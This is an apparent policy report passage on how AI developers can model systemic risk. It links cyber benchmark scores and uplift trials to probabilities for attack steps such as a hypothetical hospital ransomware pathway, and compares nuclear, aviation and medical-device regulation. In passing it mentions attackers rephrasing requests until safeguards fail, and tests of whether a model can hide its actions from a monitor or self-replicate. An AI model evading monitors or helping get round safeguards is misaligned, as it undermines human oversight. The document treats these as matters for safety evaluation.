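The argument from criticism is therefore good, but it depends on what a company does after building the model. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants wanted updates in response to new evidence, such as a more capable AI model or a new kind of attack, and not only on fixed dates. A signatory could keep a log of each criticism, the row it changed and the effect on the estimate. If the log is still empty after several releases, the company has little basis for claiming this advantage over a well-argued narrative.

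## Connecting risk pathways to evaluation results and risk indicators

A signatory's new evidence is most often a test score. Suppose its latest model solves 60% of a set of hacking exercises, and the previous one solved 40%. In step 3 of the hospital pathway, a low-skilled group gets into a hospital's network with the model's help. No exercise measures the chance of that, so someone has to decide how much the higher score should raise the estimate.

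A score can overstate the danger because evaluators give a model a small, self-contained problem that they know has a solution, and a failed attempt has no consequences. A criminal group doesn't know whether the hospital has a flaw it can exploit, and a clumsy attempt may alert the staff. A score can also understate the danger, because a group may spend weeks on one target or find better prompts than the evaluators did.

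Analysts who use a score like this as a risk indicator need to link it to the chance of success at a step in the risk pathway. At present, that link comes mostly from experts.

### From a hacking exercise to a probability

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* describes a complete link from benchmark results to a risk estimate for one step in a cyberattack scenario. In this step, criminals who have tricked an employee of a large company with a targeted email try to develop and deploy malware. The researchers chose it because it depends on coding skill, which many benchmarks test. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%.

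The indicator was Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises. Each exercise comes with the time the fastest human team took to solve it, a rough measure of difficulty. The researchers picked five exercises, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that exercise were the hardest their AI model could solve.

The experts worked in two separate groups. These are the averages of their final estimates for the first four exercises, calculated from the published answers:

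| Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |

Suppose a company tests a new model, and the hardest exercise it reliably solves took people 180 minutes. That is 47% of the way from 123 to 244 minutes, so a straight line between the two averages gives about 41%. The company can update the step this way without reconvening the panel. The study fitted a Bayesian curve instead of a straight line, which gives less weight to points where the experts disagreed.

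The 41% estimate is for criminals who can use everything the model can do. If safeguards deny usable help to six in ten groups, the figure for those groups returns to 25%, and the average becomes 0.4 × 41% + 0.6 × 25%, or about 31%. A signatory needs both the 41% and the 31% figures for its Model Report.

The 41% figure is the weak point, and neither group would accept it. On the same straight line, Group A's answer is 48% and Group B's is 31%. Group A thought that many criminal groups lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard exercises would help them greatly. Group B thought that real malware development involves many messy, connected problems that isolated exercises leave out, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Only five experts gave usable answers for the harder exercises, so the average depends heavily on how many of them happened to be in each group.

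### Cybench and BountyBench in the cyber models

Murray and colleagues used the same kind of link in all nine of their cyber-attack models. The appendix to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists many candidate indicators, from code-exploitation exercises to multi-agent simulations. But Murray and colleagues wanted realistic tests with fixed scoring, tasks they could rank by difficulty, and room for models to improve. They considered about two dozen tests and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

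BountyBench has no measure of difficulty, so the team improvised one to turn scores into levels of ability. They had a language model rank the 47 tasks from easiest to hardest in several ways, combined the rankings, and asked a cybersecurity expert to check part of the result. The best system they knew of had solved five tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the team treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had actually failed most of those 14 and solved three much harder tasks. Counting solved tasks would have put it at level 5 instead of 14.

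For Cybench, they tried three ways of placing Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the scale used for the simulated experts. They describe the results as almost perfectly consistent, although two methods placed the model at an exercise that took people 43 minutes and the third placed it at one that took 11 minutes.

For ransomware attacks on small firms, the simulated experts' most likely values for five of the steps were these:

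| Step | Benchmark | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | BountyBench | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Run malicious code | BountyBench | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gain higher privileges | BountyBench | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Encrypt data and disable recovery | Cybench | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Collect a ransom | Cybench | 30% | 34% | 30% |

These changes are small compared with the uncertainty. The middle 90% of simulated values for getting into the network with the best AI of October 2025 runs from 18% to 93%. At two of the steps, the simulated experts also gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI, as they sometimes do.

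The link between benchmark and step is weakest in the last row. Cybench contains no negotiation, and the team chose it because its cryptography exercises give some indication of how well an attacker could encrypt the victim's files. The human experts on the same scenario found it hard to generalise from a benchmark to this step. Some pointed out that developers now train models heavily on technical work, so a model that excels at coding may be no better at persuading a company to pay.

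When they discussed the first row, they expected almost no help from a model that solves only the easy tasks, a jump in help once models solve harder ones, and little change after that. A company that drew a straight line across the jump would overestimate the danger of models just below it and underestimate the danger of models just above it.

### When a model solves every task

GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the exercises it attempted in 2025. Once a model solves every exercise, the benchmark is *saturated* and can't distinguish that model from a better one. If a signatory's next two models both solve every BountyBench task, the table gives each a 77% chance of getting into the network, even if the second model is far more capable.

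The last column therefore marks the end of the scale, not the maximum risk. A signatory whose model reaches it should treat the values as applying to the weakest model that could have got a perfect score. The signatory then needs a harder indicator and new expert estimates. Running some older models on both the old and new benchmarks would show how their scores correspond, so the signatory doesn't mistake a change of benchmark for a change in risk.

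Models have improved considerably since October 2025, so a company using these tables today may find its model already at or near the end of the scale. Estimating once and then updating with little effort works only while the benchmark can still measure improvements in models.

### Trials with people and simulated networks

A more direct approach is to give people the model and measure what they achieve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in dual-use biology, which can also be used to cause harm. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI models from mid-2025. The five laboratory tasks represented parts of the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. On the main measure, 5.2% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6%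 of the group without it.

The researchers registered their analysis plan before they learned the group assignments, so they could not choose a measure to suit the result. Language models' strong performance on biology benchmarks had raised concerns that they could help novices, but the trial is a good reason not to infer uplift directly from such scores.

It is much weaker evidence that the models gave no help. If the groups were about equal in size, the percentages mean that four people succeeded with AI and five without. A rough 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so the models could have almost tripled novices' chances. Suppose a company had thought it equally likely that the models double novices' success rate and that they make no difference. Under Bayes' rule, this result would reduce the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 29%.

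In a pathway for a biological attack, the trial provides evidence about the step in which a novice does the laboratory work. It does not show whether the novice can choose a dangerous virus, get the materials, produce enough of the virus and release it. It also does not show how much a model would help a trained biologist, or what models released since mid-2025 can do.

For cyber-attacks, the UK AI Security Institute used *cyber ranges* in 2026. These are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a chain of steps, such as finding a way in, moving between computers and reaching a target. A range can show how the steps depend on one another. Suppose a model succeeds at each of three steps 70% of the time in separate tests. Multiplying these rates gives a 34% chance of completing the whole chain. If the model then completes the chain in 50 of 100 runs on the range, it is more likely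 to succeed at one step when it succeeds at the others, and 50% is the better estimate.

In the hospital pathway, results from a cyber range mainly inform steps 3 and 4, getting into the network and disabling clinical systems. If nobody defends the simulated network, the results don't show whether hospital staff would notice an attack in time. They also measure what the model can do when evaluators run it, which may be more than a low-skilled group could achieve with it. A trial in which novices use the model on the same range would help estimate that difference. Neither test would measure how many groups want to attack hospitals or how long an outage lasts.

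Benchmarks are still useful where such tests are impossible. Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can run a realistic trial with a state's best hackers, and that trials can only measure models that already exist. Experts can estimate how a model that solved a given benchmark task would help attackers, even if no model has solved it yet.

### What public benchmarks cover

Linking a step in a risk pathway to an evaluation result also requires a benchmark that tests something relevant to that step. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani et al., 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and propensities listed in the Code. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate, or present false information as fact, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication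 or autonomous AI development, which are central to loss of control.

The result is weaker evidence about specialist tests. Five of the six benchmarks cover general knowledge, reasoning, common sense and social bias, and the sixth tests whether models repeat falsehoods. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks, and Cybench was not in the collection. They show that a signatory can't fill in a loss-of-control pathway with scores from the general benchmarks that companies commonly publish. The signatory would need tests designed for the purpose, such as a test of whether a model can hide its actions from a monitor.

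*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., September 2026) describes the Systemic Risk Index. The researchers start from the Code's four specified risks and look for benchmarks relevant to each. The index combines 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and covers 18 models, with higher scores meaning safer answers. The researchers rewrite each item in four ways and place it in a simulated task with documents and earlier messages.

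Results in the index can be combined by taking either the average or the worst case. If a model safely handles four versions of a harmful request and helps with the fifth, it scores 100 four times and 0 once, which gives an average of 80 and a worst case of 0. The 18 models score between 14 and 37 points lower under worst-case scoring than under averaging.

The worst-case score is more relevant to step 2 of the hospital pathway, where a group tries to get usable help, because a persistent attacker can rephrase a request until something works. But the fall from the average to the worst-case score does not prove that particular wordings defeat the safeguards, because chance alone can produce a fall. If a model has a 90% chance of answering safely each time, whatever the wording, it averages 90, but all five answers are safe only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), which is a fall of 31 points. An attacker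 with five tries would benefit whatever the cause, but a developer would need to know the cause to fix the problem.

The scores are also not probabilities, so a score of 60 doesn't mean that attackers succeed 40% of the time. A blind audit found that only 83% of the sampled rewrites kept the original harm, so some low scores may come from rewrites that ask a different question. Users can also lower the scores of more capable models. In a risk model, safe behaviour such as refusals would affect step 2, while capabilities such as hacking skill would affect step 3. Emmerson and colleagues present the index as a summary of evidence, not a complete measure of risk. Only 10 of the 21 people who tried it reported understanding what a score does not represent.

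### Choosing the next test

Analysts can also use the link in the other direction, starting with the risk model to decide what evaluators should test. In the invented figures for the hospital case, 40 attempts with the model's help lead to 2.7 successful attacks a year. A sensitivity analysis of the three steps might give this:

| Step | Plausible range | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
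| Get into the network | 0.40–0.50 | 2.4–3.0 |
| Disable clinical systems before staff notice | 0.25–0.75 | 1.35–4.05 |
| Outage lasts long enough to affect care | 0.25–0.35 | 2.25–3.15 |

The company accepts at most 1.96 expected attacks a year, one more than the 0.96 expected without the model. Only the second row includes values on both sides of that limit. A test on a cyber range with people defending the network could change the decision, while another network intrusion benchmark might make the first row more precise but would not change the decision.

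This is a good reason to build a risk model even if its total is unreliable. In practice, the answer may be less clear. Murray and colleagues found that their four factors (attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage) all contributed similarly to the uncertainty, and testing an AI model cannot determine the number of attackers. Their models did reveal a gap that evaluators can fill, since neither of the two benchmarks they used directly tests social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving attackers access.

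### New information or repackaged opinion

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data link a benchmark score to a change in any of their factors. A sceptic could conclude that the mapping is just expert opinion drawn as a curve and presented as measurement. The two groups in the malware study saw the same exercises, but their estimates for the 244-minute one differed by 25 percentage points. The combined average rose by only about 20 points between the 7-minute exercise and that one. Some participants also felt that seeing the exercises in order of difficulty pushed them to raise each estimate, so part of the upward slope may come from the order of the questions.

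The score is still new information, because the experts did not know it when they drew the curve. Fixing the curve in advance also makes it harder for a company to explain away a bad result. If the company has committed to 48% for a model that solves the 244-minute exercise, it can't dismiss the exercise as unrealistic after the test without openly changing its risk model. A company that relies on prose also has to translate scores into risk, but it can do so differently each time.

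How informative the score is depends on which experts are right. Between the easiest exercise and the 244-minute one, Group A's estimate of the criminals' chance of success rises from 28% to 58%, while Group B's rises only from 27% to 33%. If Group B is right, the company would learn little from testing the model on such exercises. The malware study points out that more exercises of the same kind would not resolve this disagreement, and recommends tests closer to the real task and combinations of tests whose weaknesses are independent.

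Researchers could settle part of the dispute by giving novices a weak, a medium and a strong model and measuring their success at the same step. Experts would then need to estimate only the values between the three measured points, rather than the whole curve. If success hardly rose from the weakest model to the strongest, companies should stop using scores on these exercises as evidence about that step.

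## What nuclear, aviation and medical device regulators require

Like AI developers, reactor designers have to use test results and expert judgement to estimate the risk of an accident that may never have happened, and then persuade a regulator to rely on that estimate. Regulators of nuclear power, aviation and medical devices have worked out how much of this analysis the law prescribes, how much it leaves to technical standards, and who checks the result. They have also dealt with the consequences of wrong analyses.

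### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of nuclear plants. It combined event trees with fault trees to estimate how often severe accidents would happen and how much harm they would do.

Three years later, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues reviewed it for the NRC in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978). They could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but according to an NRC summary, they believed the study had "greatly understated" its error bounds. Suppose a study puts the chance of a severe accident at 1 in 20,000 a year, give or take a factor of 5, and the limit is 1 in 1,000. Even the worst case, 1 in 4,000, is within the limit. If the real uncertainty is a factor of 50, the worst case is 1 in 400, which exceeds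 the limit, so the same central estimate no longer shows that the plant is safe enough.

Lewis and colleagues also criticised the study's staff for ignoring or evading some sound comments from outside reviewers. The study was so unclear that critics struggled to follow its reasoning. Its length and complexity partly defeated the purpose of using explicit trees, which is to make criticism easier.

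The NRC accepted much of this. In a statement quoted by WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, it said it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, took a more favourable view. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's results were probably too pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than 4.

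The method remained in use after its headline number was abandoned. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that his group had commended the method. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, equipment failures and human errors compounded one another. Touzet and colleagues write that the older, fixed analysis had struggled to predict such sequences, while the new method was well suited to them. The NRC published a draft of a successor study for comment in 1987, changed the analysis substantially, and put the second version through two peer reviews.

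### Fixed accidents and probabilities in US law

In 1995, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided to use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) more widely, but only as far as was "supported by the state-of-the-art in PRA methods and data", and alongside its fixed requirements. For the NRC, the state of the art therefore limits how much a regulator may rely on PRA results, whereas under the Code it is the minimum that signatories must use.

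Current US law offers several routes to a licence. NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), known as Regulatory Guide 1.200, lists the PRA requirements in two older sets of rules, Parts 50 and 52. A company applying for a combined licence to build and run a plant must describe the plant's PRA and its results. It must have a PRA covering damage to the reactor core and the release of radioactive material before it first loads fuel, and it must upgrade the PRA every four years. The PRA must cover the kinds of event for which NRC-endorsed standards existed a year before the planned fuel loading. The company therefore knows in advance which standards apply, whereas the Code sets no such date for the state of the art.

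A newer route, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. In NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), the agency presents it as an alternative for plants that may not use the familiar water-cooled designs. The final text, in eCFR's *Analysis requirements* (2026), does not insist on a PRA. A company may use a PRA, "other systematic risk evaluations" or a combination, together with other generally accepted methods. It still has to do the following:

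- identify equipment failures, human errors and outside events that could threaten the plant;
- trace event sequences from their start to a defined end state;
- analyse a set of *design-basis accidents* with fixed methods, counting only on the equipment classed as safety-related and on specified human actions;
- update the analysis at least every five years.

The third item is a fixed guarantee. For the other accidents, eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* (2026) requires "comprehensive risk metrics" that meet objectives acceptable to the NRC, but sets no numerical limits. Part 53 also drops the older rule that a plant must withstand the failure of any single component. NRC's *Part 53* explains that the older rule did not account for how much each component contributes to overall risk.

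The NRC has since proposed a wider overhaul of Parts 50 and 52. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) describes how the NRC's draft guidance would sort the events that can start an accident by their expected frequency. Under conservative assumptions, plants would have to withstand events expected at least once in 10,000 reactor-years. Companies could use realistic assumptions for events expected between once in 10,000 and once in a million reactor-years, and could generally ignore rarer ones. To allow for uncertainty, they would compare the upper end of each event's estimated frequency range with these limits.

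The proposal would also require any single change to a plant to add less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year to the frequency of core damage, and the total to stay below 10⁻⁴. Without the limit on the total, 200 changes that each added just under 5 × 10⁻⁷ could together add almost 10⁻⁴. An AI company that compares each new model only with the previous one has the same problem, because a series of small increases in risk may never trigger a closer look.

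### Who checks a reactor's risk assessment

Regulatory Guide 1.200 is not binding, but it describes one approach the NRC's staff will accept. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society publish a standard for PRAs, which the NRC has endorsed with exceptions. Qualified reviewers from the industry compare a plant's PRA with the standard and record its strengths and weaknesses. The NRC then focuses on the main assumptions and the reviewers' concerns instead of examining the whole PRA in depth.

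This arrangement worked poorly for new methods because the 2009 version of the standard neither defined them nor set requirements for them. According to an NRC briefing, this slowed the staff's reviews and led them to lose confidence that peer reviewers could assess new methods adequately. The 2020 guide addresses this by endorsing separate requirements for newly developed methods and for their review. AI companies are in a harder position because nearly all their methods are new and they have no established standard to extend.

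Peer review can also miss mistakes that the whole industry shares, because a reviewer from another plant may not notice an assumption that their own plant also uses. In a critique that predates the 2020 guide, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, complained that plants' risk assessments assumed that reactor vessels could not fail. Yet embrittlement, a gradual weakening of the vessel's metal, had forced the Yankee Rowe plant to close. The group also said the assessments assumed no damage from ageing and fewer human errors than plants had experienced.

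The regulator needs experienced staff too. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC is losing employees faster than usual. One of its commissioners told Congress in May 2026 that the people leaving were the most senior and experienced.

### How aviation turns severity into a failure rate

The European rule on systems in large aeroplanes, CS 25.1309, starts with the effects of failures. An engineer asks, for example, what would happen if the pilots lost all their flight displays, whatever the cause. The worse the effect, the rarer it has to be. The rule expresses this in words, and the official guidance adds approximate figures:

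| Severity | Typical effect | Required rarity | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

The guidance derives the last figure from accident records. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally:

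10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The rule also says that no single failure may have a catastrophic effect, however improbable the failure is. A similar fixed requirement elsewhere in aircraft certification is that an aircraft must still be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off (Touzet et al.).

Neither the rule nor the guidance requires manufacturers to use a particular technique. In practice, most follow ARP4761A, an industry guideline from 2023. They list the aircraft's functions, rate the effects of each one's loss or malfunction, set safety requirements for the systems involved, and check the finished design against those requirements. The guideline covers fault trees, failure mode and effects analysis, and several ways to look for common causes of failure, such as a burst tyre that damages two systems meant to be independent.

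EASA certifies aircraft but relies on manufacturers' design organisations, which it approves, for part of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also delegates work to manufacturers' employees.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX under a US rule with similar severity categories. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False readings activated it repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

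Boeing had foreseen that MCAS might activate by mistake. It rated the effect in normal flight as major, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and correct it. Boeing tested this assumption by having pilots react to the nose-down movement in a simulator. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that these tests had not included the sensor failure that would cause the movement. On the accident flights, that failure also set off several warnings, so the pilots had much more to work out than Boeing had assumed.

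A catastrophic rating would have ruled out reliance on a single sensor and made the maximum allowed failure rate 10,000 times lower. The design would have been unsafe even if every later calculation had been correct, because the calculations started from the wrong category.

The review did not catch the mistake either. During development, Boeing had greatly increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface that raises and lowers the nose, and key FAA staff did not know this. By then the FAA had delegated much of the approval to Boeing employees. Congress tightened the rules on delegation and disclosure in 2020.

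The hospital pathway contains a similar assumption, that staff will notice an attack in time if the hospital has ordinary monitoring. A drill with one simple alarm would provide little evidence of whether staff would notice in time on a night when the attackers have also disabled the telephones. A signatory that uses such an assumption should therefore have evidence from conditions close to a real attack.

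### A traceable file for medical devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to manage risk throughout a device's life. They must analyse known and foreseeable hazards and estimate the risks from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The regulation does not prescribe a technique or a maximum probability of harm.

Most medical device manufacturers follow the international standard ISO 14971. It is voluntary, but a manufacturer that follows the version the EU has recognised is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Manufacturers can choose their own analysis techniques, and the standard's companion guidance describes fault trees, HAZOP and others. The record-keeping requirements are stricter, because for each hazard the manufacturer must be able to trace the analysis to the measures that reduce the risk, the evidence that they work, and the judgement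 on the remaining risk.

An entry for a pump that gives patients a painkiller might look like this:

| Part of the file | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Too much of the drug |
| Sequence of events | A nurse types 50 instead of 5.0, and the pump accepts it |
| Hazardous situation | The patient receives ten times the intended dose |
| Harm | The patient stops breathing |
| Risk control | The pump rejects doses above a limit for each drug |
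| Proof | Test results, and a trial in which nurses set the pump under time pressure |
| Remaining risk | Doses that are wrong but below the limit |

The hazardous situation is a useful extra step because exposure to a hazard does not always cause harm. If one infusion in 10,000 delivers the wrong dose, and one in 20 of those patients stops breathing, the probability of harm is 1 in 200,000 per infusion. The dose limit reduces the first probability, and an alarm that brings a nurse quickly would reduce the second. Manufacturers may use descriptive levels of probability instead of figures, provided they define the levels.

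New evidence shows which rows need revision, as with the steps of the hospital attack. If a hospital reports that nurses routinely override the limit, the manufacturer has to revisit the control, the proof and the remaining risk. A similar file for an AI model would not need failure statistics, but whether the AI Office could ask for such a file depends on the Code's wording.

For all but the lowest-risk devices, a *notified body* checks the manufacturer's work. This is an independent organisation, usually a private company, that national authorities designate and the manufacturer pays. For many devices in the middle risk classes, the notified body examines only a sample of the technical files.

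The regulation also requires manufacturers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". ISO 14971 explains this as what people currently and generally accept as good practice in technology and medicine, which need not be the most advanced solution. A manufacturer can therefore meet the requirement with a method its whole industry has used for years. Such a method would be closer to what the Code calls best practice.

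### Software without a failure rate

Software doesn't wear out as a valve does, so nobody can read its failure rate off a parts catalogue.

The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine showed the danger of supplying a number anyway. Its manufacturer's fault tree gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy, without justifying the figure, and excluded programming errors. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, which killed at least three of them. Software errors contributed to the accidents, and the machine lacked the hardware interlocks that had protected patients on earlier models.

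When medical device manufacturers can't estimate a probability, ISO 14971 now lets them take the more cautious approach of listing the possible consequences and basing their decisions on those. The software standard IEC 62304 requires them to assume that software will fail when they are classifying it by how dangerous it could be. They then consider whether anything outside the software, such as a mechanical stop, would protect the patient.

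Aviation regulators require more thorough software development where an error could do more harm. Under the standard DO-178C, software whose failure could be catastrophic has to meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 where the effect would be minor. The objectives include tracing the code back to written requirements and testing the decisions in it. Regulators don't ask for a failure rate for software, and meeting the objectives doesn't entitle the manufacturer to claim one.

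US nuclear regulators also use quality assurance for software, and their proposed new rules include it. The advisory committee warned that the draft rules cover only software needed in design-basis conditions. They would leave out software that matters to safety in other ways, such as an extra layer of protection.

The medical approach is easy to apply to an AI model. In the hospital case, the signatory would assume that the model's refusals and output filter both fail, and its estimate would stay at 2.7 successful attacks a year. This is a useful worst case, but the result is the same whether the filter stops half the groups or none. The aviation approach is harder to apply. Engineers can trace ordinary code to requirements, but nobody writes a requirement for each of the billions of numbers that training produces.

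### Models for AI?

Nuclear, aviation and medical device regulators all require the analyst to connect a failure or hazard to its consequences. The three fields differ most in their use of numbers.

| | Nuclear (US, Part 53) | Aviation (EU) | Medical devices (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method prescribed | PRA, another systematic evaluation or both; fixed methods for design-basis accidents | None in particular; most follow ARP4761A | None in particular; most follow ISO 14971 |
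| Structure prescribed | Event sequences from start to end state | Effects rated by severity; no single failure may be catastrophic | Traceable records from hazard to remaining risk |
| Numbers required | Risk metrics acceptable to the NRC, with no figure in the rule | Words in the rule, figures in the guidance | Manufacturer's own criteria, which may be descriptive |
| Independent review | NRC, often helped by industry peer review | EASA, partly through approved manufacturers | Notified body for all but the lowest-risk devices |

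Touzet and colleagues consider older industries a good model for AI. They attribute part of the large safety gains in nuclear power and aviation to risk management, with risk modelling at its core. This is plausible, but the effect of risk management is hard to separate from that of better engines, training and materials. In one arrangement they sketch, developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

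Jackson and colleagues reply that nobody can bound the failures of a general-purpose AI model the way engineers can bound those of a reactor. This objection is strongest against numerical limits, because aviation derived its figure of 10⁻⁹ from accident records, and no comparable records exist for AI-assisted catastrophes. Safety rules designed for accidents also suit the misuse of AI models less well than malfunctions. Even Part 53 relies partly on separate security rules for deliberate attacks.

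But not every part of these regimes requires stable designs. Nuclear regulators also have to assess new ones, and are struggling to do so. The advisory committee doubts that rules based on experience with water-cooled reactors will always give enough protection for advanced designs, and asks for separate assessments of their layers of defence. In August 2026, the NRC reissued its guide to PRAs for such reactors, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026), still only for trial use. The physics of new reactors is familiar, so extending these methods to them is a smaller step than extending them to AI.

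Of these requirements, record-keeping carries over best to general-purpose AI. A signatory can trace each hazard to a harm, state what its safeguards assume about people, and name the evidence for each without knowing any failure rates. It could also follow the nuclear industry by paying outsiders to review these records before the AI Office sees them. The reviewers would need a standard to compare the records with, and the nuclear profession took decades to write its own.

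## How much structure the Code's wording demands

Until AI has a standard of that kind, reviewers can compare a signatory's risk model only with the Code's wording, which is brief enough to be read in two very different ways. On a demanding reading, the signatory must use a method from the forefront of research and set out pathways to harm in a form others can check. On a permissive reading, it must think carefully about how harm could happen, in whatever form suits it, and report its conclusions.

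### The case for a demanding reading

The glossary's definitions apply wherever a defined term appears, so a signatory that promises "systemic risk modelling" in Measure 3.3 promises a structured process aimed at specifying pathways. The prose account of the hospital attack mentions a pathway but doesn't specify it, because it doesn't state what has to go wrong at each point.

Measure 2.2 supports this argument. It already requires scenarios, and Measure 3.3 requires signatories to build on them. If a prose scenario also counted as a risk model, Measure 3.3 would add almost nothing.

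The words "at least state-of-the-art" then set a minimum above ordinary practice. A signatory can't defend its method by showing that its competitors accept it, because the Code uses acceptance among providers to define "best practice", not "state-of-the-art". People easily confuse the two standards. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), an industry guide, explains the Code's "state-of-the-art" partly as "current best practices".

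Several other duties are hard to fulfil without separate steps:

- Under Measure 7.2, the Model Report must list the foreseeable conditions under which the signatory's reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. A company that has written "restoring systems from backups takes days" next to step 5 can tell that faster recovery or destroyed backups would change its estimate. A company that has only written "moderate" would have to reconstruct its own reasoning.
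- Under Appendix 3.2, evaluators must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the relevant scenario could. Somebody therefore has to state who the attackers are and what resources they have.
- Measure 10.1 requires a recorded justification for the choice of method, and "We asked our specialists to write down what they thought" would be an awkward entry.

Signatories also accept, in one of the recitals, that they should interpret the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. An account that nobody can check does little for that purpose. Finally, the Code allows only small and medium-sized companies to reduce the detail in their Model Reports to fit their capacity.

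### The case for a permissive reading

Defenders of the permissive reading can also cite the glossary. It defines a *process* as "a structured set of actions", so "structured" arguably describes what the staff do rather than the form of their document. On that reading, a team follows a structured process if it reviews past hospital attacks, interviews specialists, has a second team challenge the conclusions and then writes an essay. The definition also requires only that the process be "aimed at" specifying pathways.

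The Code's drafters chose to prescribe methods in more detail for model evaluations than for risk modelling. Appendix 3 requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, describes the qualifications of the people who run them, and suggests that 20 business days is enough time for most. Risk modelling has no such appendix. Measure 3.4 accepts "moderate" as an estimate in the same paragraph that requires state-of-the-art estimation methods, so the drafters evidently thought that a state-of-the-art method could produce a result in words rather than numbers.

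Two recitals support the same reading. One calls for scrutiny, and especially the level of detail in documents, to be proportionate to the risk. The other treats "alternative means" of achieving equal or better safety more efficiently as an advance in the state of the art. The Model Report also needs to contain only "a description of the results" of the risk modelling, which suggests that the AI Office doesn't normally need to see the risk model itself.

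Some of these arguments are weaker than they look. A signatory that relies on alternative means has to *demonstrate* equal or superior outcomes, and nobody can yet do this for a risk model written in prose, or for any other way of modelling a catastrophe that has never happened. The argument from the Model Report overlooks part of Measure 7.3, which calls for the results "and any information relevant to understanding them". Under the glossary, the list that follows is a minimum. A reader can't understand a result such as "moderate" without the assumptions behind it. In any case, a short report doesn't justify superficial modelling, since the AI Office can ask for the records.

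The argument from Measure 3.4 is much stronger. It shows that "state of the art" in the Code does not always mean quantitative. The demanding reading's argument from Measure 2.2 is about as strong, because it keeps Measure 3.3 from being redundant. The two arguments are compatible, since a signatory can specify every step of a pathway without giving a probability for any of them.

Each side can cite recitals in its support, so the recitals don't settle the matter. In EU legislation, recitals help interpret the binding provisions but cannot override them, and it would be odd to give the recitals of a voluntary code more force.

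How much discretion providers should have is also a policy question. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that giving providers extensive discretion could weaken the constraints on AI agents. Letting each signatory decide for itself what counts as a pathway could weaken the duty to model risks in the same way.

### What the AI Act itself requires

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act requires providers to evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, but it mentions neither the state of the art nor risk modelling. The duty to use state-of-the-art modelling methods therefore comes from the Code.

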